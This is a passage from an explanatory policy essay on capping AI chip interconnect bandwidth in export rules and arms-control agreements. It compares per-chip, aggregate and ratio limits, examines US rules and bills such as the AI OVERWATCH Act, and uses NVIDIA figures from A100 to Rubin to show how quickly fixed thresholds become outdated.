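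Under the ratio cap, B could either slow each chip's links to 0.75 or keep them at 1 and raise each chip's computing speed to 1.33. The second choice would bring B's total computing speed to 533, a third more than A's, so a cap that A proposed to restrain B could leave B ahead.

Huawei's current chip has a little over half the link bandwidth of NVIDIA's, but 4.6 times as much bandwidth per 16-bit operation.

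Each side in such a negotiation can make a plausible engineering argument for the unit that favors its own machines. Negotiators would do better to agree first on the training they want to prevent or slow down, then exchange figures for all four units. They should also compare the machines each side would have after its cheapest redesign, because builders may soon replace the present machines once the cap is in force.

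### Joining two limits

Using two limits together can split the burden between rivals. In the example, suppose they agree that every machine must meet both a per-chip limit of 1.5 and an aggregate limit of 300. A must slow its links from 2 to 1.5, and B must reduce its total from 400 to 300, so each gives up a quarter of its link bandwidth. Their training speeds may not fall by the same amount.

This works only if the agreement restricts machines that exceed either limit. If it restricts only those that exceed both, it restricts neither rival, since A is below the aggregate limit and B is below the per-chip limit. The American chip rule of 2022 had this weakness.

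Joining two conditions with "and" makes a ban more lenient but a permission stricter, and "or" does the reverse. For example, under the January 2026 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews a chip case by case only if its TPP and its memory bandwidth are both below their limits. A chip that exceeds either limit loses this easier review.

A rule with several narrow conditions can cover very few chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an American tariff of January 2026 applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and to chips in a second, similar window. NVIDIA's H200 is inside the first window. A chip with the same processors but 5,100 GB/s of memory bandwidth would be slightly better, yet outside both windows. This may be acceptable for a tariff aimed at particular products, but a bandwidth cap written this way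 would encourage builders to make the better chip.

An "or" has the opposite fault of covering too much. When BIS dropped the interconnect condition in 2023, the controls reached many more products, including powerful gaming chips, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to that update. Lawmakers can deal with this through exemptions. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would require a licence to send China any chip that meets one of several tests:

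- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a lower TPP together with a high performance density
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s
- interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s
- memory and interconnect bandwidth that add up to at least 1,700 GB/s

The bill exempts ordinary central processors, as well as chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Without the first exemption, a server processor with many fast lanes could need a licence because of its interconnect bandwidth alone.

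The added tests would catch the H20. Its TPP and performance density are just low enough to pass the first two tests, but its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s is far over the limit. The test on the sum would close a smaller gap by also controlling chips that stay under both separate bandwidth limits, such as one with 1,390 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,090 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, or 2,480 GB/s in all.

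But the bill doesn't define interconnect bandwidth. A chip with the B200's links would exceed 1,100 GB/s if an official counted both directions, but not if they counted only one.

A ratio is more useful alongside a limit on total compute. If total compute can be at most C and bandwidth per unit of compute at most R, total link bandwidth can't exceed R × C. With a compute ceiling of 400 and a maximum ratio of 0.75, rival B could no longer comply by making its chips faster. It would have to slow its links or replace some of its chips. Smaller clusters would also be limited in proportion, so one with half as much compute could have only half as much bandwidth. But most of the restriction would probably come from the compute ceiling, and a side that accepted it might see little need for the ratio.

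American law already pairs a ratio with an absolute figure. Its performance density test, which measures TPP per unit of chip area, applies only above a minimum TPP. Without that minimum, the test could cover tiny chips with very little computing power. A chipmaker can lower the density by spreading the same processors over a larger area, which wastes silicon but leaves the chip about as good for training.

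A per-chip limit combined with a limit on domain size is stricter than an aggregate cap with the same total bandwidth. An aggregate cap of 7.2 TB/s allows eight chips with 900 GB/s each, or 72 chips with 100 GB/s each. With separate limits of 900 GB/s per chip and eight chips per domain, a builder can't accept less bandwidth per chip in exchange for more chips. That matters for mixture-of-experts models, which benefit from larger domains until their experts fit in one domain.

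Builders could still put more dies in each package, and they could join many domains through fast network ports. Closing these two gaps would require separate limits on each package's computing speed and network bandwidth. An inspector could check all four figures without a full wiring map, but the parties would have more definitions to argue about.

### How fast would a threshold age?

NVIDIA's figures show how quickly a fixed cap can become outdated. The table combines NVIDIA's list for its last three generations with the A100 figures from TechSpot's *Nvidia NVLink Fusion delivers 14x more bandwidth than PCIe Gen5*.

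| Chip | Links per chip | Per-chip link bandwidth, two-way | Chips in the largest listed domain | Aggregate domain bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 12 | 600 GB/s | 8 | 4.8 TB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 18 | 900 GB/s | 8 | 7.2 TB/s |
| B200 (2024) | 18 | 1,800 GB/s | 72 | 130 TB/s |
| Rubin (2026), preliminary | 36 | 3,600 GB/s | 72 | 260 TB/s |

Using the lower Rubin figure of 3,000 GB/s from NVIDIA's current specifications, per-chip bandwidth grew fivefold in six years, doubling about every 2.6 years. Aggregate bandwidth grew 45-fold, mostly in one step between 2022 and 2024, when domains went from 8 to 72 chips. A threshold on aggregate bandwidth could therefore seem reasonable for years until a single product made it obsolete.

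A limit on single links would have missed two of the three increases in per-chip bandwidth, because NVIDIA alternated between adding links and making them faster. The A100 and H100 both have links of 50 GB/s, and the B200 and Rubin both have links of 100 GB/s, according to the preliminary figures.

Interconnect bandwidth grew more slowly over longer periods. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it grew 1.4-fold every two years for two decades, doubling about every four years, while peak computing speed grew threefold every two years. Over the 20 years, computing speed rose about 60,000-fold and bandwidth 30-fold, so the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed fell by a factor of about 2,000.

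At those rates the ratio halves every 1.8 years. A maximum ratio set at half today's typical value would stop restricting ordinary new chips in less than two years, even if nobody designed a chip to evade it. The 16-bit ratio of NVIDIA's chips fell much more slowly between the H100 and Rubin. Part of the long-term decline probably comes from lower-precision arithmetic, since Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with more than a tenfold gain in computing speed.

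Makers can hold a ratio steady if they think it is worth the effort. In the 2016 HPCwire interview *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends*, McCalpin described an "immense increase in hardware complexity" that went into keeping peak memory bandwidth per processor core nearly constant.

An absolute cap, by contrast, becomes stricter as chips improve. A limit of 600 GB/s equaled the speed of the A100's fast links in 2020 but is a fifth of Rubin's, so new chips would need ever larger cuts to comply. An exporter that wants to preserve a lead may welcome that. But ordinary equipment gets faster too. NVIDIA describes both its fifth- and sixth-generation links as about 14 times as fast as the PCIe connections of the time, which implies that PCIe doubled in speed along with them. A server processor with 128 PCIe lanes would go from about 1,000 to 2,000 GB/s and still not be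 an AI chip.

Someone therefore needs the power to change the number. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* contained the same limits of 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 GB/s as the bill of April 2026. It would have let officials add new technical measures only after 36 months. At NVIDIA's recent pace, per-chip bandwidth would have grown about 2.2-fold in that time. The later bill would let officials change the limits as well as add to them, but only starting 24 months after they sent Congress a national AI strategy. By contrast, BIS expected to update the thresholds in its 2024 reporting proposal as technology advanced, according to the law firm Steptoe.

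The April bill also sets different thresholds by date. It puts a chip in a stricter category if its TPP is at least 21,000, or at least 4,800 if the chip was first marketed after 1 January 2026. A maker therefore couldn't avoid the stricter category by designing a new chip just below 21,000. A bandwidth cap could also set a lower limit for newer chips.

Another option is to tie the limit to the market, for example by setting it at a quarter of the link bandwidth of the fastest chip on sale two years earlier. That might suit an export rule meant to keep a rival a fixed distance behind. It would work badly for an agreement against large training runs, because every faster chip would raise the permitted bandwidth, while the bandwidth needed to train the forbidden model wouldn't rise and might even fall as software improved. The parties to such an agreement would have to review the limit when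 training methods improved, even if the hardware hadn't changed.
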